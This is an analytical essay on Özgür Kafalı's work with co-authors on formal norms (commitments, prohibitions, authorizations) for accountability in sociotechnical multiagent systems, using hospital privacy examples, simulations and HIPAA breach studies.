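# Özgür Kafalı on norms as a basis for accountable and ethical AI agents

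## Kafalı's position and the accountability work behind it

Özgür Kafalı is a computer scientist at the University of Kent who works on multiagent systems, security and privacy. With several co-authors, he has argued that when software agents act for different people and organizations, the system they share needs explicit norms that specify who is accountable to whom, and for what. Each agent represents one stakeholder, a person or organization with requirements on the system. It serves only that stakeholder, so it can break a rule that protects others. Norms do not prevent such violations, but they establish in advance who may demand an explanation from whom when one occurs.

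In a hospital, access software can keep a physician out of a patient's record until the patient consents, but no software can stop a physician who has read the record from talking about it. In *Desen*, Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2019) address this with a norm under which the hospital forbids disclosure and a physician who discloses anyway must answer to the hospital. They treat the staff, the patients, the hospital and its software as a sociotechnical system, which they model formally as a normative multiagent system with two tiers. The technical tier contains mechanisms, which are software controls that make an action possible or impossible whatever an agent chooses, and the social tier contains norms, which an agent can break.

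Kafalı completed a doctoral thesis at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul in 2012, on how programs can reason about commitments that go wrong. After research posts at Royal Holloway and at North Carolina State University, where Munindar Singh teaches, Kafalı joined Kent in 2018. Readers have to piece Kafalı's position together from several technical, co-authored papers, most of them about security and privacy, which do not form a general doctrine on AI. *Improving Cybersecurity* (Kafalı and Singh, 2017) is a guest editors' introduction on user accountability and sociotechnical systems. Most recently, it seems, Mahala, Kafalı and colleagues (2023), in *A normative approach for resilient multiagent systems*, again combined a social layer of norms with a technical layer of agents' actions.

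### Norms and their states

In *Desen*, Kafalı and colleagues write a norm as

n(subject, object, antecedent, consequent)

where n stands for the type of norm: c for a commitment, p for a prohibition, a for an authorization. The subject is the party whose conduct the norm concerns, and the object is the party on the other side. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is the result that the subject owes, must avoid or may bring about. Their hospital supplies an example of each type.

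| Type | Example | Meaning | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | c(physician, hospital, emergency, operate) | In an emergency, the physician will operate on patients | The physician, to the hospital |
| Prohibition | p(physician, hospital, true, share_PHI_thirdparty) | The physician must not pass a patient's protected health information to third parties; the antecedent "true" means that the ban is unconditional | The physician, to the hospital |
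| Authorization | a(physician, hospital, consent, EHR ∨ operate) | Once the patient consents, the physician may open the electronic health record and may operate | The hospital, to the physician |

Each norm changes state as events occur. Before any emergency, the commitment in the first row is conditional because neither its antecedent nor its consequent holds. When an emergency occurs, the commitment becomes detached, and the physician must operate. The commitment ends as satisfied if the physician operates in time and as violated otherwise.

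Without the time limit, "has not operated yet" would never become "failed to operate", and nobody could establish a violation. Kafalı and colleagues therefore pair every event with a complement, a second event that represents the first not happening within the time allowed. Only one of the two can occur, and once it has, it cannot be undone. A physician who operates an hour too late has still violated the commitment, however good the reason for the delay.

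A commitment enters a fifth state, expired, when its antecedent can no longer come true. For example, a commitment that depends on a patient's consent can expire if the patient arrives unable to give it. The emergency commitment may never expire, since another emergency is always possible.

### Why the granter of an authorization is accountable

In the last row of the table, an authorization places a duty on the party that grants it. Kafalı and colleagues take this idea from the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, a founder of the modern logic of obligation and permission. Whoever grants an authorization must ensure that nothing blocks the other party once the condition holds. The row may look like a mistake because people usually think of a permission as just the absence of a ban, which leaves the hospital that grants it with nothing further to do. But suppose the patient has consented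 and the physician still cannot open the record because the hospital never issued a password. The hospital has then violated the authorization, and the physician is the one entitled to complain.

This departs from the rule Singh gave in 2013 in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*. Under that rule, an authorization is violated when the subject acts although the condition does not hold, as when a physician reads a record without consent. There is no violation if the condition holds and the subject does not act. An authorization in the *Desen* sense forbids nothing, so a designer who wants to keep physicians out of records before consent must add a prohibition or a technical mechanism.

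The newer reading was partly present in the older paper, since Singh lists an authorization among the liabilities of the party that grants it. Chopra and Singh (2014) drew the conclusion in *The Thing Itself Speaks* that someone who holds an authorization and cannot use it has standing to complain against the granter.

### Legal relations instead of customs

These norms resemble law more than manners. Singh (2025), in *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, a set of course slides, calls legal concepts the oldest model of norms. Besides von Wright, the main legal influence is Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist of the early twentieth century who analysed rights as relations between two parties, so that one party's claim is always the other's duty. Singh explicitly borrows little from Hohfeld, citing him for the idea of a power and following him only "loosely". A power is the ability to change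 the norms themselves, for instance by admitting a new member to an organization. But every type of norm in the 2013 paper has Hohfeld's two-sided form, with one party's liability being the other's privilege.

A custom lacks that second party. In *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, the later journal version of their 2014 paper, Chopra and Singh describe a group whose custom is that the last person to leave the meeting room switches off the lights. The custom is only an expectation until the organization recognises it as legitimate. Then whoever leaves last becomes accountable for the lights. Such a norm need not have legal force. Chopra and Singh say that many of the norms in their examples do not, though those that protect patients' privacy do.

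Singh sets aside how a group comes to hold its norms, whether through legislation or habit, and considers only norms with some contractual force. That restriction is sensible for writing a specification, but it means the framework starts after the parties have agreed on what they may expect of one another. In many disputes, reaching that agreement is the hard part.

### From governing peers to calling someone to account

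Singh developed this form of norm for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a $400 million project planned for thirty years, through which laboratories, teachers and members of the public share underwater vehicles, buoys and data. The project owns few of these resources, and no participant has authority over another. Singh therefore distinguishes management, in which superiors direct subordinates, from governance, in which peers administer their own dealings. At the time, participants did this "by phone call", and Singh wanted a representation that software could use when thousands of parties were involved.

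One scenario shows why it can be useful that people are able to break norms. Two laboratories agree that neither will publish joint results alone. A researcher then finds a severe algae bloom beneath the surface of Chesapeake Bay and goes straight to the press. This violates the agreement, but the sanctioning process absolves the researcher because public health was at stake. A control that made publication impossible, if anyone could have built one, would have blocked this warning as well as gossip.

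*Desen* keeps the core of this account, including three types of norm, but omits context and two other types, powers and sanctions. In the 2013 paper, a norm names its context, the organization within which it arises and to which a wronged party can complain. Kafalı and colleagues mention sanctions as a way to recover from a violation, but a *Desen* norm by itself does not identify who would hear the complaint.

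The precise sense of "accountability" comes from the two papers by Chopra and Singh, who define it as the standing of one party, the account-taker, to expect certain conduct of another, the account-giver, and to call on that party to explain itself. They distinguish this from traceability, the ability to tell who performed an action, which computer scientists had often called accountability. They argue that traceability helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. For example, a perfect log would trace a leak of patient data to the nurse responsible, but the patient may hold the hospital accountable instead. Similarly, the log would trace a network outage to an outside attacker, but a customer may hold the network provider accountable.

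Chopra and Singh also separate accountability from punishment. In their example, a nurse, Bob, must not give a patient a controlled drug without a prescription and would lose a bonus for doing so. If being accountable meant only facing the penalty, Bob could lose the bonus and owe nobody an explanation. If the patient is flat-lining and Bob knows that nobody will punish him, the penalty theory implies that he is no longer accountable. Yet he plainly still has to explain why he gave the drug, and he may be rewarded for it. Chopra and Singh conclude that penalties and rewards come after accountability and are not part of its definition. I think the example is persuasive mainly because Bob still has to explain himself when he expects no penalty.

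Only people and organizations can be accountable in this sense. Chopra and Singh write that it makes little sense to hold a meeting scheduler accountable for scheduling the meeting; the software must have an operator who is accountable. *Desen* states its norms between agents, but those agents represent stakeholders. Singh had already described an agent as the surrogate of a party that has its own standing. "Accountable agent" is therefore shorthand in this literature for an agent that keeps track of the norms and acts on them for a person or organization that answers for the result.

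To illustrate the idea, Chopra and Singh reworked a published study of ten recurring problems with patient transfers in a 501-bed hospital. Nurses near the end of a shift, for example, held back the news that a bed was free because reporting it would bring an hour of cumbersome work. Patients also waited in the emergency department for hours because the nurse in neurosciences was not ready to take the handover report. In the journal version, Chopra and Singh have neurosciences commit to the hospital to report each bed as soon as it comes free. Neurosciences also authorizes the emergency department to upload its report at any time, and the emergency department commits to doing so promptly. Chopra and Singh concede that the nurses may still not comply, but the hospital would then have grounds to complain. They report no trial of the new requirements on a ward.

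### What Kafalı's papers add

Chopra and Singh offer a vocabulary for requirements. Kafalı's papers turn norms into something that a computer can check. Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2016), in *Revani*, complained that engineers consider the social side of a system early on and then leave it out of the specification. *Desen* puts it back by altering a classic formula from software engineering. In the usual version, assumptions about the world (A) and mechanisms (M) must together guarantee the requirements (R). Kafalı and colleagues add the norms (N):

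A, M, N ⊢ R

A model checker, a program that explores every sequence of states a system can pass through, then tests whether the guarantee holds. It first looks for a state in which all the norms are satisfied together, since norms that can't all be kept at once are useless. It then checks that the requirement is met on every path from such a state. The guarantee is that if the agents keep their norms, the stakeholders get what they asked for. The check excludes paths on which an agent breaks a norm, so a positive result doesn't show how well the system copes with a violation.

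When the check fails, the designer revises the norms. To support this, Kafalı and colleagues define when one norm is stronger than another. Chopra and Singh had proposed such an ordering for commitments, and Kafalı and colleagues extend it to all three types of norm. A commitment is stronger when it applies under a wider condition or requires more. A physician who commits to operating and running a clinic at all times makes a stronger commitment than one who commits only to operating in emergencies. The third addition is testing, with human participants and with a simulated community of hospitals. *Desen* is a general framework, with a hospital emergency as its running example. In another system, Nova, agents negotiate norms based on their stakeholders' values.

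### Are norms enough?

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, agree that norms and commitments matter for accountability but deny that they capture all of it. Their objection is directed at Chopra and Singh, but it also applies to *Desen*, which relies on the same kind of norm. Drawing on a survey of law, politics, management and health care, they describe accountability as a process in three phases. The account-giver first reports on its conduct. The two sides then debate the report, with further questions and justifications. Finally, the account-taker reaches a judgment and may impose a sanction or a remedy, such as compensation or a change of procedure to prevent a repetition. An agent that could take part in this process would need to decide which records to keep, what to include in an account and when an inquiry is worthwhile, and knowing that a commitment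 has been violated would not settle any of these questions.

Their fictional example is an earthquake relief mission in which a delivery robot meets an uncharted obstacle and arrives hours late with supplies for the wounded. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot had followed a norm that allowed such a request only if its map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the threshold to one hour. The fault lay in the original norm about maps, which the robot had kept, and it took a round of questions to find that out. If the delivery itself were written as a commitment with a deadline, the robot would have violated that commitment, but the fault would still have been in the norm about maps.

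Chopra and Singh had come across a real case of this kind. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden disturbance in the US stock markets, investigators found no firm that had broken a rule. They pointed instead to a complex pattern of trading, which left much to explain without a violation to start from.

Chopra and Singh have an answer, part of which they gave in advance. In 2018 Cranefield, Oren and Wamberto Vasconcelos had listed abilities that an accountable agent needs, including explaining its reasoning in dialogue and adapting that reasoning afterwards. Chopra and Singh replied that these abilities are useful for agents that respond to accountability requirements. On this view, the abilities concern how an agent is built and don't change the definition of accountability. Their framework also lets a designer add norms about what follows a violation. In their example, the hospital commits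 to demoting a charge nurse who fails to mark a clean bed as available. A designer could similarly add a duty to keep records or to explain a late operation on request.

Cranefield and Oren partly address this. They accept that many of the missing elements, including answerability and log-keeping, can themselves be norms. They also describe work by Matteo Baldoni and colleagues, who define an accountability agreement as a special kind of norm that records when one party may request an account and what form the account should take. They object that this approach suits agents who share a view of the task, for whom a single report is enough. Parties that differ in what they know and in which norms they recognise will have to argue.

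So the reply succeeds for the duty to give an account but falls short on the account's quality. A hospital can commit its physicians to explaining every late operation, and the model can register whether they gave an explanation. The hospital still has to judge whether the explanation was good, and neither side has yet shown how an agent could make that judgment. Cranefield and Oren present a research agenda, not a working system.

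## A hospital emergency: written norms against software controls

The main case in *Desen* is about who may learn of a patient's condition under HIPAA, the US law that protects health information. Ordinarily, a physician needs the patient's consent before speaking to the family. Patients can also ask for confidential communications, which Kafalı and coauthors take to rule out even consulting a colleague. Then a national emergency fills the hospital with patients who cannot consent, and the hospital calls in outside physicians. Families need news, and the outside physicians need information about the patients they treat but must not pass it on.

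The technical tier handles access to records. Once the authorities declare an emergency, the software no longer requires consent and opens the records of all emergency patients. The rules about sharing are norms in the social tier.

Kafalı and colleagues set three requirements:

- No third party may receive a patient's health information without the patient's consent.
- In an emergency, physicians must be able to inform the family even without consent.
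- Patients must be able to request confidential communications in ordinary times, but such an arrangement must lapse in an emergency.

They start from a design that is too blunt to meet all three. Its central norm is one broad prohibition:

p(physician, hospital, ¬consent, share_thirdparty ∨ share_outside_physician ∨ share_family)

Without consent, the physician must not share information with third parties, outside physicians or the family. This rule meets the first requirement but fails the second because it has no exception for emergencies. It partly meets the third, since patients can request confidentiality at any time but the arrangement doesn't lapse when it should.

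### Splitting the ban

The repair takes three steps, each applying a "pattern", a reusable template for changing a norm or a mechanism. The first step replaces the broad prohibition with three narrower ones. Two of these do not apply in an emergency, so physicians can then talk to families and outside colleagues.

This creates a new problem. The original ban applied only to the hospital's own physicians, so an outside physician who learns something from them is free to repeat it, and the first requirement fails. The second step therefore adds a prohibition addressed to the outside physicians. The prohibitions then look like this:

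| Who must comply | When it applies | What they must not do |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | No consent | Share with third parties |
| Physician | No consent and no emergency | Share with outside physicians |
| Physician | No consent and no emergency | Share with the family |
| Outside physician | Always | Share with third parties |

The hospital had authorized patients to request confidential communications at any time, and the third step authorizes this only outside emergencies.

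In an emergency, US law can waive the penalties for breaking a privacy rule while keeping the rule in force. In April 2026, after severe storms and flooding in Hawaii, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) waived sanctions and penalties for hospitals there that failed to comply with five provisions of the privacy rule, including the duty to get a patient's agreement before speaking with family. The waiver covers only hospitals that have started a disaster protocol, and lasts for up to 72 hours. In *Desen*, the prohibition itself switches off when the emergency begins. Kafalı and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns do not yet include sanctions, and without them a designer can't write a duty that continues while its penalty is suspended. Chopra and Singh's separation of accountability from punishment would suit this law better.

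The law is also more permissive in ordinary times than the model suggests. According to HHS, providers may always share information for treatment, including when they consult one another, without the patient's authorization. If a patient is unconscious, a provider may already inform the family when that seems to be in the patient's best interests. A hospital can adopt stricter rules of its own, but as an account of HIPAA, the case exaggerates how much an emergency changes the rules.

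### Replacing the ban with software

The alternative design replaces the broad prohibition with a technical mechanism, such as a plugin that stops physicians from downloading or copying what is on the screen when consent is missing. Kafalı and colleagues keep the new prohibition on outside physicians in case the software fails. They also change the consent software so that a request for confidentiality no longer cancels a patient's consent during an emergency.

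Kafalı and colleagues compare the two designs using two rules of thumb. A mechanism costs more to implement than a norm costs to enforce, and a norm carries more risk because people can violate it. By these rules, the first design is cheaper but riskier than the second. They point out that these rules don't account for the purpose of a particular norm or mechanism.

The second design has two further problems that they don't discuss. As written, the block applies whenever consent is missing. In their model no patient can consent during a national emergency, so the software seems to stop physicians from informing the family in exactly the situation the second requirement describes. An exception for emergencies would fix this. The other problem is harder to fix. The design drops the broad prohibition and lists no other norm against disclosure by the hospital's own physicians. A physician can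 get around the plugin by reading the screen and then talking about it, without violating any norm the hospital could hold them to.

Other patterns work in the opposite direction, replacing a software control with a norm. Suppose a computer logs physicians out after 15 minutes of inactivity. Staff who find this too restrictive may share passwords or write them down, which is worse for privacy than a longer session. The designer can instead extend the limit to two hours and have physicians commit to logging out whenever they leave the computer unattended. Software is better for tasks that people forget. Kafalı and colleagues cite a photocopier whose uncleared memory exposed more than 300,000 patient records, and suggest a plugin that clears the memory automatically. They drew these patterns from health-care law and real breaches, and say the collection is not exhaustive.

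### What the model checker verifies

In *Revani*, the forerunner of *Desen*, Kafalı and colleagues illustrate model checking with a small example. A physician logs in to a computer, may open a patient's record and may log out at any point. The model checker represents the possible sequences of events as branches of a tree. The requirement is that a physician who opens a record must eventually log out. Some branches meet it because the physician never opens the record, or opens it and logs out later. On one branch the physician opens the record and never logs out, so the design fails and the checker reports that branch as a counterexample.

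The designer can then add a commitment to log out and restrict the tree to the branches where physicians keep that commitment. This removes the bad branch, so the requirement holds.

Some requirements, like the ban on disclosure without consent, must hold in every possible course of events. The requirement about families is weaker. A design meets it if a physician informs the family during an emergency in at least one possible course of events, even if no physician has a duty to do so.

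The older formula, A, M ⊢ R, contains only assumptions and mechanisms, so "physicians keep patients' secrets" had to be an assumption, like "nobody can log in during a power failure." The formula A, M, N ⊢ R adds norms. Writing the statement about physicians as a norm identifies who is accountable if it is false. But if physicians reveal secrets, the requirement may still fail, just as it may when an ordinary assumption is wrong.

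Kafalı and colleagues say that *Desen* allows for agents that violate norms, and they criticise earlier work on privacy by Adam Barth and colleagues for assuming that agents always comply. Yet their test of correctness leaves violations out. They also assume compliance in the hospital specification, which lists physicians and outside physicians as "trustworthy" and stipulates that trustworthy agents keep their commitments and obey their prohibitions.

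The result for the disclosure requirement is close to a tautology, because if no physician tells a third party, no third party finds out from a physician. The check is more informative about how norms interact. It can show that loosening one ban lets information leak through outside physicians, or that a right to confidentiality conflicts with the emergency rules. A designer could easily miss either problem in a longer list of norms.

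In *KONT*, Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2017) had already criticised verification methods that eliminate the paths on which agents violate norms, and their criticism applies to the later check in *Desen*. *Revani* had a second mode that dropped the assumption of compliance to find which requirements fail when someone breaks a norm. In *NANE*, Kafalı, Singh and Williams (2016) generated the possible histories that violate each norm, while conceding that some violations may be necessary, for instance to save a life. *Desen* leaves a closer study of violations to future work.

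### Getting help to patients and preventing harm

The choice between the two hospital designs is a tradeoff between "safety" and "liveness", two properties that computer scientists have long distinguished. A system has safety if nothing bad ever happens, and liveness if something good eventually happens. Rules that keep outside physicians away from patient records improve safety, but in a disaster they reduce liveness because fewer patients get treatment.

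In *KONT*, Kafalı and colleagues argue that neither liveness nor safety can be guaranteed in its usual form when people are free to break norms, so they redefine both in terms of accountability. Liveness means that something good will eventually be done unless someone is held to account for an infraction, and safety means that nothing bad happens without someone being held to account. For example, physicians should always be able to open patient records, and if they can't, the network administrators must answer for the downtime.

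These definitions are realistic about people, but they greatly lower the standard. A hospital that leaked records every week would count as safe as long as somebody was held accountable for each leak. That may be the most that norms can guarantee, but it is much less than a patient would understand by "safe".

Kafalı and colleagues then compared two sets of norms in a computational experiment on surgery. The strict set kept outside physicians from operating, and the relaxed set let them help in exceptional conditions. They scored each set on liveness, which is the share of 48 possible procedures that the norms support, and on safety, which falls as outside physicians perform more of the supported procedures.

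| Norms and score | Ordinary times | Emergency | Server down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict norms, liveness | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Relaxed norms, liveness | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Strict norms, safety | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Relaxed norms, safety | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

In ordinary times the relaxed norms have no disadvantage. In an emergency they support 35 procedures, compared with five under the strict norms, but their safety score is very low. That score depends heavily on the scoring rule, which counts any operation by an outside physician as a bad outcome, however well it goes and whoever is accountable for it. Under the strict norms, a hospital whose server has failed cannot operate on anyone, yet it still scores a perfect 1.00 for safety. The scores therefore illustrate the trade-off but don't measure how much harm outside help would do.

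### Do the patterns help designers?

To test whether people could use the patterns, Kafalı and colleagues recruited 32 graduate students in computer science and paid them $20 each. All of them learned to write requirements as norms. Half also received a guide to the patterns, and the other half received a basic explanation of how to refine a norm. The students used pen and paper to write and revise specifications for two health-care scenarios and for access to rooms in a university building.

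Kafalı and Ajmeri marked the results against their own model answers. They measured coverage, the share of the model answer's norms that a student had written down, and correctness, the share of a student's norms that appeared in the model answer. The group with patterns reached 65% coverage against 62% for the control group, and 67% correctness against 62%. It took 63 minutes against 58. None of these differences was statistically significant.

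The results were clearer for inexperienced students. Among those who knew nothing about norms, students with patterns scored 78% for correctness, compared with 58% for students without them. Among those with no industry experience in conceptual modelling, the scores were 79% and 57%. Both differences were significant. Coverage was also higher with patterns, at 75% against 61% in the first group and 76% against 56% in the second, but these differences were not significant.

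These gains call for some caution. Only 40% of the participants were unfamiliar with norms, so the first comparison involves about a dozen people, and Kafalı and colleagues report no correction for the number of subgroup tests. Newcomers with patterns averaged 78% and the whole group averaged 67%, so the students who already knew about norms must have done worse with the patterns than the beginners did. Kafalı and colleagues don't explain this difference. The patterns may be an aid that experienced designers don't need.

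The students rated the patterns 4.4 out of 5 for helpfulness and gave 4.27 to the idea of a tool that would list possible refinements. For *Revani*, Kafalı and colleagues had built a tool that suggests revisions. Every revision it suggests meets the requirement in question, but it may fail to find one. A full design tool for *Desen*, which would hide the formal logic from practitioners, remains future work, as does a larger study with practitioners.

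### Simulated hospitals

The simulation is the only part of *Desen* where physicians break norms. Kafalı and colleagues modelled a community of 100 residents with one hospital. Residents fall ill at random, and outbreaks make every new illness critical. When the community's average health drops below a threshold, the hospital declares an emergency and brings in outside physicians. The eight settings combine few or many physicians, low or high rates of illness and outbreaks, and low or high reliability of the people or the software. Each simulation ran three times for 10,000 steps.

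They compared five designs. Three were their own benchmarks: norms only, mechanisms only, and a mix in which software blocks online publication while norms govern sharing with families and outside physicians. They assembled the other two from the students' answers.

| Design | Residents alive, out of 100 | Unauthorized disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Norms only | 56.91 | 0.97 |
| Mechanisms only | 34.48 | None |
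| Benchmark mix | 59.15 | 0.19 |
| Students with patterns | 61.71 | 0.95 |
| Students without patterns | 57.63 | 0.97 |

The paper is inconsistent about what the middle column measures. Its main results present these averages as residents alive, but an appendix labels the same numbers as average community health and lists lower averages for survival, such as 44.97 for norms only and 28.11 for mechanisms only. The designs rank in the same order either way.

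Survival differed across the designs in an overall test, but no pairwise difference was significant, not even the large gap between mechanisms and norms. The privacy result is firmer. The mix had significantly fewer unauthorized disclosures than norms alone, and there is no sign that it led to more deaths.

Kafalı and colleagues attribute the poor result for mechanisms to catastrophic failures when the software was unavailable during the treatment of a critically ill patient. They assumed the software worked either 90% or 70% of the time, which is a low standard for a system on which lives depend. Reliability within that range made little difference to the software-only design, which scored 18.36 at 90% availability and 18.10 at 70%, on the measure used in the table, when physicians were few and outbreaks frequent. Norms alone scored 61.01 and 54.35 in the same settings. The two designs scored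 much closer together when outbreaks were rare.

Oddly, the norms-only design did better in communities with more illness. This is likely because outbreaks trigger the emergency that brings in outside physicians, who can get to work under norms but are held up by unreliable software. Software that worked 99.9% of the time might well close the gap, but the simulation didn't include any. In the simulation, the software-only design also never leaked information, even when its controls were down, so its failures harmed patients but not their privacy.

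The assumptions about how often people comply with norms matter most for disclosures. Staff physicians complied 90% of the time, and outside physicians either 90% or 70%. In a well-staffed hospital with frequent outbreaks, lowering outside physicians' compliance from 90% to 70% raised average disclosures from 1.29 to 2.02 under norms alone, but only from 0.24 to 0.30 under the mix. This supports using software to prevent disclosures, the one act it can block without interfering with treatment. However, the settings did not vary how often the software in the mix failed.

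The design with the best survival came from the students who had the patterns, but it isn't a typical answer. Kafalı and colleagues built it from four solutions, after discarding those that had too many errors or didn't use the patterns. They credit its score to one extra norm, which commits physicians to informing the family in an emergency. In the control group's design, physicians wait for the family to ask. The extra norm's advantage depends on a rule that the researchers wrote into the simulation, which gives a critically ill patient a 25% chance of recovering a step sooner if the family knows about the illness.

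## When norms are broken: failed commitments, health-data breaches and a factory

The correctness check in *Desen* assumes that agents keep their norms. Much of Kafalı's other work starts with a norm that someone has already broken.

### Why a commitment failed

Kafalı's doctoral thesis, *Automated reasoning on exceptions in commitment-based multiagent systems* (2012), supervised by Pınar Yolum, distinguished noticing that an exchange between agents has gone wrong from finding the source of the problem. Kafali, Chesani and Torroni (2010), in *What Happened to My Commitment?*, had already tried out an algorithm for the second task, diagnosis, which handled commitments with deadlines, on an online delivery. *Exception diagnosis in multiagent contract executions* (Kafalı and Torroni, 2012) gives a detailed example of such a delivery.

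A customer, Federico, orders a Harry Potter novel from Amazon and pays through the bank HSBC on a Monday. Under the contract, Amazon must deliver the book within five business days after the bank verifies the payment. HSBC verifies it on Wednesday, so Federico expects the book by the following Wednesday. But HSBC does not notify Amazon until Friday, and Amazon counts its five days from then. When the second Wednesday passes without a book, Federico believes Amazon has violated its commitment, while Amazon believes it has two days left.

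Kafalı and Torroni call this misalignment, because the two agents have different views of the same commitment. Misbehavior is when their views match but the party that owes the result fails to produce it. The term does not imply bad intent. For example, Amazon would have misbehaved if it had passed the delivery to its courier, UPS, with the wrong deadline.

In *Desen* a norm has a single state at any moment, but here each party works out the state from what it has observed. Federico and Amazon share the terms of the contract, and no central authority monitors them. Federico therefore starts the diagnosis by sending Amazon a request, and the two then exchange their beliefs about the relevant commitments. Amazon may have to involve UPS. The procedure ends by identifying either a misalignment or a culprit. If the parties disagree only about the deadline, Federico can adopt Amazon's later date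 and wait.

Chopra and Singh had proposed preventing misalignment by having the party that expects a result tell the other party whenever the condition comes true. Under their proposal, Federico would have told Amazon about the verified payment on Wednesday. Kafalı and Torroni prefer to investigate only after a failure, since failures may be too rare to justify the extra messages.

Kafalı and Torroni's simple repair favours the store, even though Federico had the right date. The contract counts from the verification, not from the day Amazon hears of it. The bank caused the confusion, but no one is held accountable when the diagnosis is misalignment. Kafalı and Torroni also assume that agents are honest and cooperative during diagnosis, if only to protect their reputations. Without that assumption, a store that was late could falsely claim that the bank had notified it late.

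### Health-data breaches as broken norms

This kind of diagnosis requires a commitment that both sides accepted. With a data breach, it may be unclear whether any written rule covered the conduct. In *How Good is a Security Policy against Real Breaches?*, Kafalı, Jones and colleagues (2017) examined this by comparing HIPAA with 1,577 incidents from HHS's public list of breaches affecting 500 or more people.

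They write both the law and the breaches as norms. Each policy clause becomes a norm, and each breach becomes the norm that someone violated. In one case, employees of the Iowa Department of Human Services used personal email, online storage and devices for work over almost four years, which took the health information of 2,042 people outside the secure network. Kafalı and colleagues represent this as a violation of

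p(healthcare_worker, covered_entity, true, use_personal_device)

where "covered entity" is HIPAA's term for an organization bound by the law, such as a hospital.

Two undergraduate researchers independently wrote the norms for a sample of breaches. For each breach, the method also requires them to find the most relevant HIPAA clause, write it as a norm and resolve any disagreements. A program then scores how similar the breach norm is to the HIPAA norm.

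The program uses an ontology, a map of concepts and their relations, which Kafalı and colleagues built from the breach reports. It contains 104 concepts arranged as a tree, in which "physician", for instance, is a kind of "employee". For two concepts separated by d links, the score is

similarity = 1/(1 + d) × similarity of their shared properties

The program compares properties, such as a worker's employer, using the same distance rule. Two concepts with no properties in common get a nominal property score of 0.001. The score for a pair of norms is the average of the scores for their subjects, objects, antecedents and consequents.

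Suppose one norm forbids a hospital's physicians to share information with families except in emergencies, and another forbids a covered entity's healthcare workers ever to share it with outsiders. The similarity scores are 0.17 for the subjects, 0.5 for the objects, 0.001 for the antecedents and 0.1 for the consequents, for an average of 0.19. This is lower than a reader would expect, because the score falls quickly with each link in the tree.

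If the policy norm is at least as strong as the breached one, meaning that anyone who kept the policy norm would also have kept the breached one, the antecedents and consequents count as perfect matches. If the norms are of different types, the whole score drops to 0.001.

Two incidents show how widely the scores can differ. In 2014 a contractor married to an employee of the covered entity opened patient records without authorization and disclosed their contents. The researchers matched this with a clause on subcontractors, which they wrote as a ban on both acts, and the score was a perfect 1. In 2015 an employee emailed a questionnaire to patients without hiding their names from one another. The researchers wrote this as a broken commitment to use blind carbon copy. The closest clause they found permits a covered entity to disclose health information to the person it concerns. They wrote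 that clause as an authorization, so the score was 0.001.

Kafalı and colleagues scored 40 breaches, selected at random in rough proportion to the categories in the HHS data. They also classified each category as malicious or accidental misuse.

| Category | Incidents | Sampled | Type of misuse | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 642 | 15 | Malicious | 87% |
| Unauthorized access or disclosure | 338 | 10 | Accidental | 32% |
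| Hacking | 191 | 7 | Malicious | 78% |
| Loss | 129 | 5 | Accidental | 40% |
| Improper disposal | 58 | 3 | Accidental | 83% |
| Unclassified by HHS | 219 | 0 | Mixed | None |

Overall coverage was 65%, which is an average similarity score rather than the share of breaches that HIPAA addressed. Weighting the categories by the number of cases sampled gives about 84% for malicious misuse and 43% for accidental misuse. Kafalı and colleagues describe the gaps for accidental misuse as significantly larger, but they report no statistical test, and the accidental group contains only 18 cases.

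They then classified all the incidents except 47 that had no description. Of the remaining 1,530, they counted 861 (56%) as malicious and 669 (44%) as accidental. They conclude that regulating how people deal with one another matters as much as building secure software.

These figures make the boundary between the two types look clearer than it is. Kafalı and colleagues equate malicious misuse with attacks by outsiders, but they define theft in their own table as an employee taking records and disclosing them to outsiders. They also count all unauthorized access or disclosure as accidental, so that category covers more than honest mistakes and would include the contractor who opened records without permission.

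### What a coverage gap shows

A low score means that the chosen clause does not describe the conduct in the breach, or describes it only in distantly related terms. Kafalı and colleagues write that coverage measures whether an incident "has been considered by policy designers", so a low score can help designers find gaps in a policy. Across the sample, similarity was lowest for consequents, at 0.57, compared with 0.71 for antecedents and 0.78 for subjects. Kafalı and colleagues infer that HIPAA has gaps in stating what people must do or avoid.

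But a hospital's own rules may cover what HIPAA leaves out. One HIPAA clause requires organizations to "implement policies and procedures" for disposing of electronic records and the equipment that holds them. It leaves the details to each organization, whose policy might well require staff to erase a photocopier's hard drive. The study compares breaches only with HIPAA, not with organizations' own policies.

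Translating the clause into a norm also changes who is accountable. The law places the duty on the organization, but Kafalı and colleagues write a commitment from the healthcare worker to the organization:

c(healthcare_worker, covered_entity, media_disposal, erase_media)

The party entitled to an explanation is now the hospital that failed to secure its equipment. Objects matched perfectly across the sample, averaging 1.00, presumably because the researchers made the covered entity the object on both sides. The scores therefore can't measure whether HIPAA gives patients or regulators enough standing to complain.

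Some gaps may also come from how the researchers wrote the norms. If they had described the questionnaire email as a breach of a ban on revealing one patient's details to another, and matched it with one of HIPAA's limits on disclosure, the score would have been well above 0.001. Kafalı and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of modelling is subjective, even when two people do it independently.

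The study also cannot show that a better rule would have prevented a breach. The rule against the contractor's conduct matched it perfectly, and the contractor broke it anyway. Theft was the best-covered category and also the most common. That doesn't prove the rules on theft useless, since nobody knows how many thefts they deterred. To find out, researchers would need to compare organizations with and without a given rule, including those that had no breach, but this sample contains only breaches. Kafalı and colleagues accept that higher coverage does not necessarily mean better prevention, and they leave validating the measure to future work.

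### A factory that must recover

If rules can't prevent every violation, a designer can at least ask how well the system recovers. ReNo, the framework of Mahala and colleagues, tests this with requirements of the form

undesirable state → P≥p [F≤k desirable state]

Whenever the system enters an undesirable state, it must reach a desirable one within k steps with a probability of at least p. The stakeholders decide which states count as desirable and set k and p.

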